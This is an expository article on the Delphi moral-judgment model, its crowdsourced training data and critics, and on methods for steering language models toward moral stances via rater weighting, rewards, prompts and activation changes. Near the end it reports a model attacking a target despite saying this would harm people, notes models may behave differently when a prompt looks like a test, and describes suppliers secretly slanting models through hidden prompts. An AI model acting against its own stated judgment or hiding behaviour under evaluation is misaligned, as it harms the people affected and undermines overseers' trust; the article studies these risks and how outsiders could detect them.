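Most disagreement among raters was already missing from the data when Delphi's training began. ETHICS had dropped cases that divided its raters. Social Chemistry often had only one set of ratings per rule. It has about 365,000 sets for 292,000 rules, so if every rule has at least one, at least three-quarters have only one. Delphi's team also left out the workers' guesses about how many people would agree with each rule.

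The data may still contain a little disagreement between items. Workers wrote an average of nearly three rules per situation, and rules from two workers could conflict. Delphi would then train on both, but nothing in the data would mark them as two sides of a dispute.

The repeated versions also mean that the 1.7 million examples represent far fewer than 1.7 million judgments. Rephrasing an item can make a model less sensitive to wording, but it adds no information about what people think. Before the templates, there were about 291,500 labeled actions, and the comparisons from *Scruples* bring the total to roughly 320,000, less than a fifth of 1.7 million. Even these are not all independent, because one worker could write many rules, while some ETHICS labels draw on judgments from five or more people. A diagram in the 2025 journal version by Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describes the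 Norm Bank as "1.7M people's ethical judgements".

### What the "discretionary" class keeps

Social Chemistry has a class between good and bad, which the team calls discretionary, for choices that are up to the individual. This class is useful because a model without it would have to label everyday choices, such as what to eat for lunch, as right or wrong.

But the class doesn't record a split among raters. A worker who called closing the door discretionary would be saying that people may close it or not as they like, which Ruth denies. A reader can't tell from one worker's label whether everyone considers the act a matter of taste or half the public condemns it.

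The discretionary class also includes actions with little moral weight. The team's example is eating apples, which is good for people but which Delphi classes as discretionary. Because the boundary between good and discretionary is blurry, the team merged the two for its main accuracy scores. Delphi's accuracy on free-form questions was 80.4 percent with three classes and 93.5 percent with two, so about two-thirds of the three-class errors were confusions between good and discretionary.

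### Training and test results

The team built Delphi from Unicorn, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 that had been further trained to answer common-sense questions. Delphi learned to output both a class and a short written answer, and training took about 72 hours. Starting from plain T5 instead gave almost the same accuracy.

The table gives results on held-out examples, as percentages. The last column is the score for always giving the most common class.

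| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form questions, three classes | 80.4 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| Free-form questions, two classes | 93.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 98.0 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Free-form written answers that reviewers found plausible | 91.2 | 83.9 | – |
| Yes-or-no written answers that reviewers found plausible | 94.3 | 81.6 | – |

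The headline figure of 92.8 percent is the average of Delphi's two plausibility scores. Three crowd workers reviewed each of Delphi's written answers, and the majority decided whether it was plausible. This is a weaker test than whether the reviewers would give the same answer themselves. A reviewer who thinks the man at the door did nothing wrong could still find "It's rude" plausible, and on a divisive item, reviewers might find both answers plausible.

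The yes-or-no questions also seem easier than the free-form ones. Half of them are rules that the team reversed automatically, such as "It is rude to protect the feelings of others." Many reversed rules sound so odd that a model could spot them without weighing the moral question.

In the journal version, GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent and GPT-3 scored 60.2 percent, both without examples. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023, so these scores don't show how Delphi compares with current models. The comparison was also uneven at the time, because Delphi had trained on more than a million examples from the same source as the test, while GPT-4 was given no examples of how the Norm Bank's workers judged. Thirty examples raised GPT-3's average two-class accuracy by about 15 points, and GPT-4 would probably have improved too. The 60.2 percent is also an automatic score, not a plausibility rating.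 Delphi averaged about 96 percent on the same automatic measure, so the real gap between Delphi and GPT-3 was wider than the published one.

The team also used a smaller version of T5 to test how much data Delphi needed. With 0.1 percent of the training data, about 1,400 examples, the model reached 86.9 percent, and training on all the data raised this to only 93.2 percent. The variety of examples mattered more than their number. A model trained on simple actions such as "speaking" reached 87.1 percent, while one trained on a mixture that included actions like "speaking loudly in a library" reached 89.7 percent with a seventh as many examples.

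If a few thousand varied items bring most of the accuracy, anyone building a similar dataset could spend much of the remaining budget on more raters per item. About 290,000 answers would be enough for ten raters to judge each of 29,000 items, and the dataset would then include the disagreement among raters that the Norm Bank lacks.

A separate test used 259 situations that the team wrote by adding details to simple actions. Delphi's answer to mowing the lawn late at night was "It's rude," but changed to "It's okay" when the person lived in the middle of nowhere. Delphi got 88.7 percent of the situations right. The papers report a lead of 16.1 points over GPT-3 with 30 examples, but GPT-3 did better with three examples, which cuts the lead to 13.3 points.

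When a new detail changed people's judgments, Delphi's always moved in the same direction, and by the same amount 74.5 percent of the time. This is good evidence that Delphi wasn't reacting only to verbs like "kill" and "steal".

None of these scores measures whether Delphi could represent disagreement, because a model could match every label in the Norm Bank and still be unable to identify which of its answers people dispute.

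### Who the raters were

The team had no access to the original workers, so it could only repeat what the source papers report about them. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, found no demographic details for the workers behind ETHICS and *Scruples*. The details available for other datasets match the findings of larger studies of American MTurk workers, who tend to be younger, better educated, poorer and more often white than the US population. They also lean toward the Democrats, although none of the datasets recorded politics.

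Reddit users supplied many of the situations, which adds another bias. Talat and colleagues point out that Reddit users are younger and more often male than the general population. Even less is known about the crowd workers who judged whether Delphi's answers were plausible, because the team didn't ask for their age or gender.

### What went wrong

Delphi was only partly accurate about other cultures' norms. It labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, which the team considers correct. But it labeled eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive.

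To measure social bias, the team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "Poor people have the right to own property." Delphi failed to affirm the right in about 105 of the 8,094 cases (1.3 percent). The failures were concentrated among groups defined by wealth or class, which had a failure rate of 6.1 percent, and there were none for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

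Some failures may come from the wording. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a claim about current law, and that claim would be false in some places. When the team wrote "should have the right" instead, the failure rate fell to 0.2 percent. The remaining failures, which involved homeless people and people from North Korea, among others, are harder to excuse.

Delphi's low failure rate on tidy sentences did little to prevent flawed answers once the public could type anything. The team put a demonstration online in October 2021, and it had received over four million questions by the following year. According to Fraser and colleagues, users began posting flawed answers almost immediately. The team then reworded the site to stress that Delphi was a research demonstration, and updated the software to block racist and sexist judgments. One news headline described Delphi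 as justifying sacrificing colonists to make a biological weapon if this created jobs.

Jiang and colleagues report similar errors. Delphi called genocide "okay" if it creates jobs. It judged torturing a cat "in secret" to be cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" to be okay. It rated practicing the drums as acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It also rated telling someone to "break a leg" as rude. The team suggests that harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions, such as creating jobs, can change the verdict. Delphi's training did not require it to judge two descriptions of the same act alike.

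### The dispute with Talat and colleagues

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, mainly object that better accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, and they call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They first point out that the data mix moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad," but this is a health problem and wrongs nobody. Its answer to drinking coffee was "You shouldn't" for both a Mormon and a pregnant woman, which gives a religious rule and medical advice the same label.

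In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues defend including a wide range of norms, citing psychologists who see no coherent line between moral rules and social conventions. This is a reasonable defense of judgments about rudeness, but it doesn't cover the soy milk example, because an allergy is neither a moral rule nor a social convention.

The critics also object to judging situations from a few words. People sometimes choose differently when they face a dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it, and nobody can say in advance which details a judgment needs. In the test on 259 situations, Delphi could use an extra detail when someone supplied it, which partly answers the objection. But a user may not know which detail matters, and Delphi couldn't ask for it.

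Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is to treating a common view as a correct one. They argue that moral judgments can't be checked against an independent measure, the way a crowd's guess at the weight of an ox can be checked with a scale. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which is a majority view in some parts of Europe and which a model trained on judgments from there could learn. They call the result "populism without democracy" because it appeals to majorities but gives nobody a chance to vote or argue.

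Delphi's training involved less averaging than this suggests. Most items carry one worker's verdict, and the model pools these verdicts across thousands of similar items. That arguably makes the problem worse, because nobody can say how many workers would support a given answer from Delphi.

Pooling judgments also makes responsibility harder to assign. A worker can defend a judgment or take it back, but when Delphi answers a new question, it may give a verdict that none of the workers gave, and nobody is clearly answerable for it.

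Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to an opinion survey and reply that nobody should use it as a moral authority. The demonstration carried a warning against doing so. They also admit that people may treat it as an authority anyway, and that their own tests apply standards of right and wrong. For example, using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a benchmark excludes the opinions of anyone who supports slavery.

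In one experiment, the team used Delphi to guide a story-writing model. The model proposed five possible next sentences, and the program picked the one Delphi scored as most morally acceptable. Reviewers rated the finished stories as more caring and fair than those from other methods, with no loss in language quality. This looks like a good use of an imperfect ethics model. But when the scores are used to choose what another system writes, they guide conduct, even if the team intended them only as descriptions.

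The two sides also disagree about whether an ethics can be built from conflicting judgments. Talat and colleagues argue that conflict is expected in a description of opinion, but that a system of ethics built from it would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues call this a philosophical mistake. Scientists often begin with conflicting measurements and correct them through better sampling or theory. Moral philosophers likewise begin with conflicting intuitions and revise both intuitions and principles until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium.

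The reply is right about ethics in general, since consistent principles can come from inconsistent starting points, but it barely helps defend Delphi. Philosophers notice a conflict, give reasons and change their minds, while Delphi was only trained to predict labels. The team concedes that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies in the way these theories require, so its verdicts on the tortured cat are unsurprising.

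### Which moral theory Delphi's answers fit

Fraser and colleagues put questions from standard morality questionnaires to Delphi's public demonstration, which its developers had by then updated. People answer these questions on a scale, but Delphi gave only three classes of answer, so the researchers rewrote each statement several ways and counted how often Delphi agreed.

Delphi's answers gave most weight to personal autonomy, then to religious ideas of purity and order, and least to community. On a second questionnaire, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. Both results resemble those of young Americans. People who call themselves liberal also tend to put care and fairness first. The researchers had predicted this from what they knew of the raters.

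The second questionnaire is weaker evidence than the first. In early trials, Delphi agreed with every statement and rejected almost every direct denial, so the answers didn't distinguish one value from another. The researchers therefore added mild disagreements, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history," and measured how consistently Delphi rejected them. The scores may partly reflect how Delphi handled words like "rarely" and "sometimes".

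The third questionnaire measures agreement with two parts of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good. Delphi agreed with every statement based on counting everyone's welfare equally, such as that a person must sacrifice a leg if this is the only way to save a stranger's life, but with none of the statements that allow harming someone for the greater good. This combination isn't utilitarianism, though many people would find it attractive.

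It isn't a settled principle either. An earlier version of Delphi accepted genocide for the sake of jobs, which trades an extreme harm for a benefit. The updates may have removed that error by the time of the questionnaire. But the contrast with its questionnaire answers suggests that Delphi learned which answers usually go with which phrases, and that a questionnaire written in familiar phrases can make those associations look like a moral theory.

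### Adding rules from above

Rawls later argued that ethics must draw on both common opinion and general principles of justice, using the principles to correct the opinion. The team tried two ways of adding such a correction.

Delphi+ was trained on the Norm Bank and on reviewed answers to 78,131 questions selected from those people had typed into the demonstration. Many of the questions were about gender, race, religion or nationality. At least three workers reviewed Delphi's answer to each question and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The retraining cut failures on the human rights test from about 105 to 55 and hardly changed accuracy on the Norm Bank. The failure rate for religion rose from 0.2 to 0.4 percent.

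Only the choice of questions was top-down, since ordinary workers still supplied the answers. Seeing Delphi's answer first may have drawn workers toward it. But Delphi+ handled disagreement better than the original in one respect, because the team kept all the answers in the training data when workers disagreed.

Delphi-Hybrid adds explicit rules to Delphi. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it rewrites the phrase in several ways, splits it into parts, and uses Delphi to judge each version and part. It also predicts likely consequences and checks them against ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill". It then looks for conflicts, such as the one between the negative "mass genocide" and the positive "achieve a greater good".

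To decide which judgments to keep, the program maximizes

Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + Σ *xᵢⱼ*.

*xᵢ* is 1 if the program keeps judgment *i* and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is that judgment's weight. The second sum covers only conflicting pairs of judgments, and *xᵢⱼ* is 1 if the program drops at least one judgment in the pair and 0 if it keeps both. The final answer is the majority among the remaining judgments, which is negative for the genocide example.

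The weights determine how many rules it takes to override Delphi. Delphi's judgment of the whole phrase has a weight of 3, while a rule or a judgment of one part has a weight of 1. Suppose *k* rules agree with one another but contradict Delphi's judgment of the whole phrase. Keeping everything scores 3 + *k* and dropping Delphi's judgment scores 2*k*, so dropping it scores higher only when at least four rules contradict it.

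Jiang and colleagues tested this on difficult, morally charged questions from the demonstration. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on those questions but fell by 2.0 points on ordinary Norm Bank items. The gain is modest for such an elaborate system. The system's main advantage is that people can see which judgments produced an answer and correct a faulty rule.

The test again used a single label for each question, the majority judgment of five workers. The team scored the questions on which all five agreed separately from those on which they didn't. It says it chose Gert's principles only as a demonstration and that other rules would work too. The hotel chain could add its rule about giving callers a polite hearing without recruiting new raters.

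## Steering a model toward one moral stance

The hotel chain wants its assistant to hold that people always owe a caller a polite hearing. It could write that rule into a system like Delphi-Hybrid, or it could steer an ordinary model by changing the answers the model learns from, the rewards it trains on, the prompt it receives or the numbers inside it. Researchers have shifted models' choices with all four methods, mostly on questions that closely resemble the ones they used to develop the method.

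### Changing whose answers count

A builder can steer a model without writing a single new label, just by choosing the raters. Suppose 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B would call an act wrong. If A supplies 70 percent of the raters, the pooled share who call it wrong is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

If B supplies 70 percent instead, the share is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

Changing who rates a case can change its majority label from "wrong" to "not wrong", even if nobody changes their mind. This can easily happen by accident. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) points out that the values a model learns from human feedback depend on who gave the feedback.

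A builder who has already collected the answers can get the same result with weights. If a sample is 70 percent A and the builder wants it to count as 30 percent A, the builder weights each A rater's answer by 3/7 and each B rater's by 7/3. Survey researchers use such weights to correct samples that don't match the population. The arithmetic is the same whether the builder is correcting a slant or introducing one, so a reader has to check the target mix and the reason for it to tell which.

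Weighting also reduces precision. The effective number of raters is usually approximated as (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is each rater's weight. Here, 100 weighted answers are about as informative as 57 unweighted ones. The builder also needs a record for each rater that includes their group membership. Jury learning applies the same weighting idea to a trained model's predictions.

Reweighting can't produce a stance that neither group holds. The pooled share in this example stays between 20 and 80 percent however the groups are weighted. If hardly anyone in either group thinks every caller deserves a polite hearing, the hotel chain needs new labels.

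### Training on verdicts written for one theory

When Jiang and colleagues retrained Delphi on 100 examples from each of the five ETHICS categories, it did better than comparable models trained on the same examples. A model already trained on everyday moral judgments may therefore need few labels to adapt.

This is weak evidence that Delphi could adopt a moral theory, because the categories test different judgments. In some justice items, the model judges whether someone has a reasonable excuse for treating a person differently, while in the utilitarian items it judges which of two situations is more pleasant. A model could do well on both without having to choose between fairness and total happiness.

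In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained models on cases where moral theories conflict. They started with 680 dilemmas on which human raters had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 then reasoned through each dilemma and chose an action once under each of three theories: utilitarianism, deontological (duty-based) ethics, and virtue ethics, which is based on what a person of good character would do.

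In one dilemma, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who can't fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two labels are to refuse. The theories conflicted on only 171 of the 680 dilemmas. An and Du trained on the first 119 of these and tested on the last 50.

Researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each moral theory. Each copy wrote four answers to a dilemma, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other action and lost 3 for making no clear choice. It also earned 0.3 points for each word on a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points. Even with the full vocabulary bonus, an answer that chose the wrong action earned only 1 point, less than the 3 points for choosing the right action without using any listed words.

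The test prompt didn't mention any theory. The scores show how strongly the models' choices favored each one:

| Theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Duty-based ethics | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

An and Du calculated these scores by measuring how often a model matched each theory, then applying a formula that magnifies the differences and makes the three scores add up to 1, so the scores are not percentages of choices. Depending on a constant in the formula, a lead of about 40 percentage points over the other theories could be enough for a score of 0.96. They also chose the best scores from repeated checks on the test dilemmas during training, which inflates the results. The duty-based model's score peaked halfway through training and then declined.

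The order of the options is a bigger concern. Across all 680 dilemmas, the first action matches duty-based ethics 74.7 percent of the time and utilitarianism 58.5 percent of the time, so the utilitarian action must come second in at least 110 of the 171 dilemmas where the theories conflict. A model that learned to choose the second option would match utilitarianism on at least 64 percent of these dilemmas and duty-based ethics on at most 36 percent. Shuffling the options would show how much of the improvement comes from their order.

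Training the model toward virtue ethics failed, which An and Du suggest was because the model already favored it. However, its starting score was 0.586, which left plenty of room for improvement.

A deeper problem is that the labels reflect Claude Sonnet 4's interpretation of each theory. Many utilitarians would refuse to kill the wounded soldier, because armies that kill helpless enemies give everyone a reason to fight to the death. A builder who wants a utilitarian model has to decide which utilitarians to follow, and should have some of them check the labels.

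Another option is to compute the labels from a formula. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does this for a game in which two players can cooperate or cheat each other. The researchers calculated the best moves for a purely selfish player and for one with moral motives, then trained GPT-4o on the results. Anyone can recompute such labels and see exactly what stance they express. But few everyday dilemmas have payoffs that a formula could use.

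### Rewarding moral choices in a game

Tennant and colleagues also used a game, but rewarded the model for its moves instead of giving it examples to copy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector might get 4 and the other nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

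The researchers trained Gemma 2, a small language model, with two kinds of moral reward. The duty-based reward penalizes the model for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round. The outcome-based, or utilitarian, reward is the sum of both players' points.

With the payoffs above, the two rewards lead to different behavior only toward an opponent who has just defected. In that case, the duty-based reward is the same for either move, but the utilitarian reward is still higher for cooperating, which raises the total payoff from 2 to 4 if the opponent defects again and from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperates. A test against opponents who always cooperate therefore wouldn't reveal any difference between the two models.

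Both rewards changed how the model played. Tennant and colleagues also showed that moral rewards could undo a selfish strategy a model had learned earlier. Some of the new behavior carried over to other simple games, although the utilitarian model tended to cooperate too much. This may be because it was trained on the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always increases the total payoff. "Always cooperate" therefore earns exactly the same rewards as "do whatever produces the largest total", so the rewards could not teach the model the difference.

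Like a written guideline for raters, a moral reward makes its values explicit. But each reward covers only a small part of a moral theory. For example, a reward based on the duty not to betray people who cooperate doesn't help a model decide whether to lie to a dying friend.

*Pedagogical Games* tests whether lessons from games carry over to different situations. The researchers trained models with moral rewards on games made up only of numbers, with no moral language. This reduced harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings by 35 percent at best, and only when the models had trained on repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Two-player games of returning favors, which are closer to the prisoner's dilemma, didn't have this effect. The game's difficulty also had to suit the model's ability. A builder therefore can't assume that good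 behavior in one game will transfer.

### Describing the stance in a prompt

Steering a model with a prompt takes a few sentences, without the data and computing power that training needs. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, used prompts to steer language models' decisions in medical triage, the process of deciding which patients to treat first. They wrote 62 scenarios about six attributes of a decision-maker: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing to treat current patients, moral desert (favoring patients who have behaved well) and utilitarianism. The researcher who wrote each scenario labeled its choices as high or low on the attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels.

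In one scenario, an ambulance crew is loading a wounded man when they learn that he is an armed robber. The clerk he shot is inside the shop, in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for one. Taking the robber is the choice that scores high on continuing care.

The researchers steered a model by defining the attribute in the prompt and describing how a person high or low on it behaves. They then had the model answer five times with the prompt for the desired level and five times with the prompt for the opposite level. Each answer to the desired-level prompt counted as a vote for the option chosen, and each answer to the opposite prompt as a vote against the option chosen.

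Suppose the goal is high fairness. With the high-fairness prompt, the model chooses A three times and B twice. With the low-fairness prompt, it chooses A four times and B once. The program subtracts the low-fairness count from the high-fairness count, so A scores 3 − 4 = −1 and B scores 2 − 1 = 1. It picks B, although the high-fairness prompt produced A more often. The second step favors the answer that most distinguishes the desired stance from its opposite, which could make the steered model more extreme than a person with that attribute would be.

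The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the target, averaged over the six attributes.

| Model and method | High target | Low target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, no steering | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompt | 79.6 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompt and opposite prompt | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Falcon 7B, no steering | 60.6 | 39.4 |
| Falcon 7B, prompt and opposite prompt | 46.5 | 48.9 |

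Steering worked well with Llama 2 and hardly at all with Falcon, a weaker model. Sampling Llama 2 five times with only the desired prompt did no better than a single answer, so the gain came from the votes against. Both models are now very old, and current ones follow instructions far better. The comparison between attributes is also unreliable, because protocol had only three scenarios and utilitarianism had 21.

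The labels can surprise people. In another scenario, a medic can give six patients a moderate chance of survival each, or give three a high chance and the other three a low one. Hu and colleagues label the second choice as avoiding risk. If the chances are 50 percent for everyone in the first case, and 90 and 10 percent in the second, the expected number of survivors is three either way. The number varies less in the second case, with a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1.2, so the label fits the researchers' definition. But a hospital that asked for a "cautious" model might be shocked to find it choosing to leave three patients with a low chance of survival.

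### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Hu and colleagues steered a model toward one attribute at a time. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* presents Dynamic Moral Profiling, a method that uses many combinations of values to reproduce the spread of judgments in a population, and tests it on the Moral Dilemma Dataset.

They first counted how often forum members mentioned each of 60 values when explaining their judgments. For example, autonomy made up 5.5 percent of all mentions. They then estimated a separate set of frequencies for each topic, using a Dirichlet prior to keep the estimates close to the overall frequencies when a topic has little data. In the standard calculation, a value's estimated share of the mentions in a topic is

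(*n*ₖ + α*g*ₖ) / (*n* + α),

where *n*ₖ is the number of times people mentioned value *k* in that topic, *n* is the number of mentions of all values in the topic, and *g*ₖ is the value's overall share. The researchers set α to 10, which is like adding ten imaginary mentions that follow the overall frequencies. If a topic had only ten mentions and three were of autonomy, the estimate would be (3 + 0.55)/20, or about 18 percent instead of 30. With 300 mentions out of 1,000, it would stay at about 30 percent.

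For each dilemma, the program then draws as many value profiles as there were human judgments, such as respect 0.5, honesty 0.3 and harmony 0.2. It puts each profile into a prompt with an instruction to judge entirely by those weights, and the model gives a verdict and a reason. Counting the verdicts gives the model's split.

The average gap between the model's split and the human one fell to 8 percentage points, from 22 for the panel of models. The model's reasons also became more varied. The ten most common values made up 51.3 percent of mentions, down from 81.6 percent but still well above the share in people's explanations.

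Giving the models a forum user's age and gender didn't help, and neither did two versions of a profile built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care, loyalty and purity. The researchers conclude that 60 specific values guide a model better than six broad categories.

Another explanation is that giving a model dozens of different profiles scatters its verdicts, which makes them look more like those of a divided public. The researchers could test this by drawing the 60 values at random, regardless of how often people mention them. If random profiles closed the gap just as well, the human frequencies wouldn't explain the improvement.

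The researchers also fitted the profiles on the same dilemmas they used for scoring. They calculated the overall frequencies from all the human explanations in the dataset and describe no separate test set. This probably helped the method only a little, because a profile contains the values people often mention, not their verdict on a particular dilemma. Still, the values common in a topic could hint at how people usually judge dilemmas on that topic. Fitting the profiles on half the dilemmas and scoring the other half would show how much the overlap helped.

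The results for the most divisive dilemmas are harder to accept. The gap reportedly fell from 31 points to 5, but each dilemma had only about 32 answers, so even a perfect model should show a gap of about 7 points by chance. The researchers may have averaged the splits over several dilemmas before comparing them, which would let errors in opposite directions cancel out.

A builder who wants one stance could use the same prompt with a fixed profile. The hotel chain might choose consideration 0.7 and respect 0.3. But a list of values leaves a lot of room for interpretation, since respect could also mean honoring the wish of the man at the door to be left alone. The chain would get more predictable answers by stating its rule about callers outright.

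### Changing the numbers inside a model

A builder with access to a model's internal workings can also change its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it. The usual method is to record the activations for answers that express the desired stance and for answers that express the opposite, then subtract the average of the second set from the average of the first. The builder multiplies this difference by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations whenever the model answers a new question. This requires no retraining, and the strength is easy to adjust. However, the two sets of answers may differ in other ways too. If the answers expressing the desired stance were also longer and more apologetic, the model might pick up only those traits.

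In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a permanent and much narrower change, meant to bring models that disagree with the others closer to a shared judgment. They took 42,501 dilemmas from the forum behind *Scruples* and had GPT-4o-mini write short, neutral summaries. Several models then scored the acceptability of each one from 0 to 1 under five theories.

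The researchers combined the scores into a single probability that an act is acceptable, using an adaptation of Dawid and Skene's method with models in place of human raters. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.66 on acts the method classed as acceptable and 0.42 on the rest. Llama 2 13B averaged 0.53 and 0.40, a smaller gap, so its scores had less influence on the result.

Llama 2 13B agreed least with this combined judgment, especially on duty-based ethics and utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues therefore retrained copies of the model's embeddings for the names of these theories. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word or piece of a word. They trained only these copies and a small output layer. The training loss rewarded agreement with the combined judgment and penalized moving the embeddings far from their original values.

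The F1 score for Llama's agreement rose from 37.7 to 59.0 out of 100 on duty-based ethics and from 41.6 to 49.8 on utilitarianism. When the researchers added a fifth model, Moonshot, to the original four, the improvements shrank to about six points each. In a group of four Llama models that agreed poorly with one another, Llama 2 7B got slightly worse on both theories after training. The researchers consider this a strength of the method because it didn't create a consensus where none existed.

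The combined judgment includes no human judgments, so a higher score shows only that one model has become more like the others. Yuan and colleagues say they want to correct misunderstandings and leave reasonable minority views alone, but their method selects models for correction by low agreement, which can't distinguish the two. Ruth would be an outlier by this measure. A builder using this method should first read the outlier's answers and decide whether they show a confused idea of duty or a defensible one.

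### New situations, side effects and conduct

Most of these experiments tested a steered model on items very similar to those used to steer it. An and Du's 50 test dilemmas were new but came from the same collection and had the same format. The hotel chain's guests will describe situations that no collection contains, often in several messages and with details missing. Finding out how a steered model handles them requires testing it on real questions.

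Steering can also change judgments the builder wanted to leave alone. An assistant that learns to defend giving people a polite hearing might tell a frightened guest to open the door to an abusive ex-husband. Training Delphi+ on corrected answers reduced its failures on the human rights test overall but increased them for religion. Yuan and colleagues assume that adjusting a few embeddings won't affect the rest of the model, but acknowledge that this needs more testing.

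To catch this, the builder can compare the model's answers before and after steering on three sets of cases. In the first set, the stance should change the answer, as with the salesman. In the second, it should make no difference, as with kicking a dog. In the third, the stance applies but something more important overrides it, as with the ex-husband. The last two sets are needed because the worst failures occur there.

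A model can also give the right verdict and then act against it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that language models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoff. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute and found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently attacked a target even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

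Tennant and colleagues rewarded a model's moves in a game. This at least trains behavior directly, though moves in a game are very different from decisions at work. If the hotel chain's assistant also answers the phone, the chain should check whether it hangs up on salespeople, as well as whether it calls hanging up rude.

### Misuse and how an outsider could detect a slant

A supplier could secretly choose a hospital's priorities using the same methods that let the hospital choose them openly. Hu and colleagues warn that malicious actors could use similar techniques for their own ends. Prompts are the easiest method because they need no training and users rarely see them.

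*ALIGN* (2025), which builds on Hu's triage scenarios, shows that a prompt can reverse a model's triage decision. In one scenario, a thief and the person who tried to stop him both need treatment, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without steering, the model prioritizes the thief because of his injuries. When prompted to favor moral desert, it prioritizes the other person, citing that person's greater "moral merit." A patient who waited longer because of such a prompt would have no way of knowing that someone had chosen the rule.

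An outsider who suspects such a slant can test for it by varying one detail at a time. For example, the tester can describe two patients with identical injuries, make one a thief, and swap their positions in half the cases. If the theft doesn't affect the model's choices, the model should choose the thief about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 60 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, requires about 200 different pairs. Repeating the same pair 200 times would show only how the model treats that pair.

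Testing a model for a suspected moral stance requires items on which that stance and the alternatives lead to different answers. All three theories led to the same action on three-quarters of An and Du's dilemmas, so a model's answers to those dilemmas can't be used to tell which theory it follows.

A slant can also lie in how a model weighs two kinds of mistake. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) treats a triage decision as a combination of a probability and a value judgment. The researchers asked models how likely it was that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, what they would recommend. If *p* is the probability of an emergency, and missing one is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a consistent decision-maker refers the patient when *pr* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as

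*p* > 1/(1 + *r*).

A model that refers patients whenever *p*, the probability of an emergency, is above 0.1 is acting as if a missed emergency were nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The researchers found the ratio that best fit each model's decisions across 1,248 versions of the cases. They needed only the models' text answers, so an outsider could do the same.

The method was designed to study and steer triage decisions, but it could also help expose a slant. For example, the ratio might be 9 for insured patients and 4 for uninsured patients with the same symptoms. The model would then refer insured patients at a 10 percent chance of an emergency and uninsured patients only at 20 percent, even though each decision might look reasonable on its own. This test would miss a slant in the probabilities themselves, so the outsider should also compare them between the two groups.

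Finding a slant doesn't prove that anybody chose it. Qwen favored virtue ethics before An and Du trained it toward any theory, and Falcon leaned toward the high end of Hu's attributes without steering. Comparing the product with its base model, if available, gives a better idea of what the supplier changed. But a hidden prompt could apply only to certain users or topics, and a model could behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. An outsider who finds nothing can't rule out a slant, so a hospital should also ask the supplier for the prompts, training labels and rater weights.

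*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* also describes a design that would make the slant easier to inspect. The model gives only the probability, and the hospital applies its own cutoff. The value judgment is then a single published number, which patients and doctors can dispute without testing the model.

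## Deciding what the model should say when people are divided

Even if a model always predicts correctly how raters will split, its builder must still decide what it should tell users. Suppose Nina tells her brother, "I should be able to help you move on Saturday." A friend then offers her a concert ticket for that day, and she goes to the concert instead. Of 100 raters, 60 call this wrong and 40 don't. Nina asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong.

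### Five policies for one dilemma

| Policy | Reply to Nina | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| State the majority view | "Yes, it was wrong." | Hides that 40 percent disagree |
| Report the split | "In a survey, 60 percent called it wrong and 40 percent didn't." | Gives no reasons |
| Set out the main positions | "Some would say your brother was relying on you. Others would say you never promised." | Can make a rare view look common |
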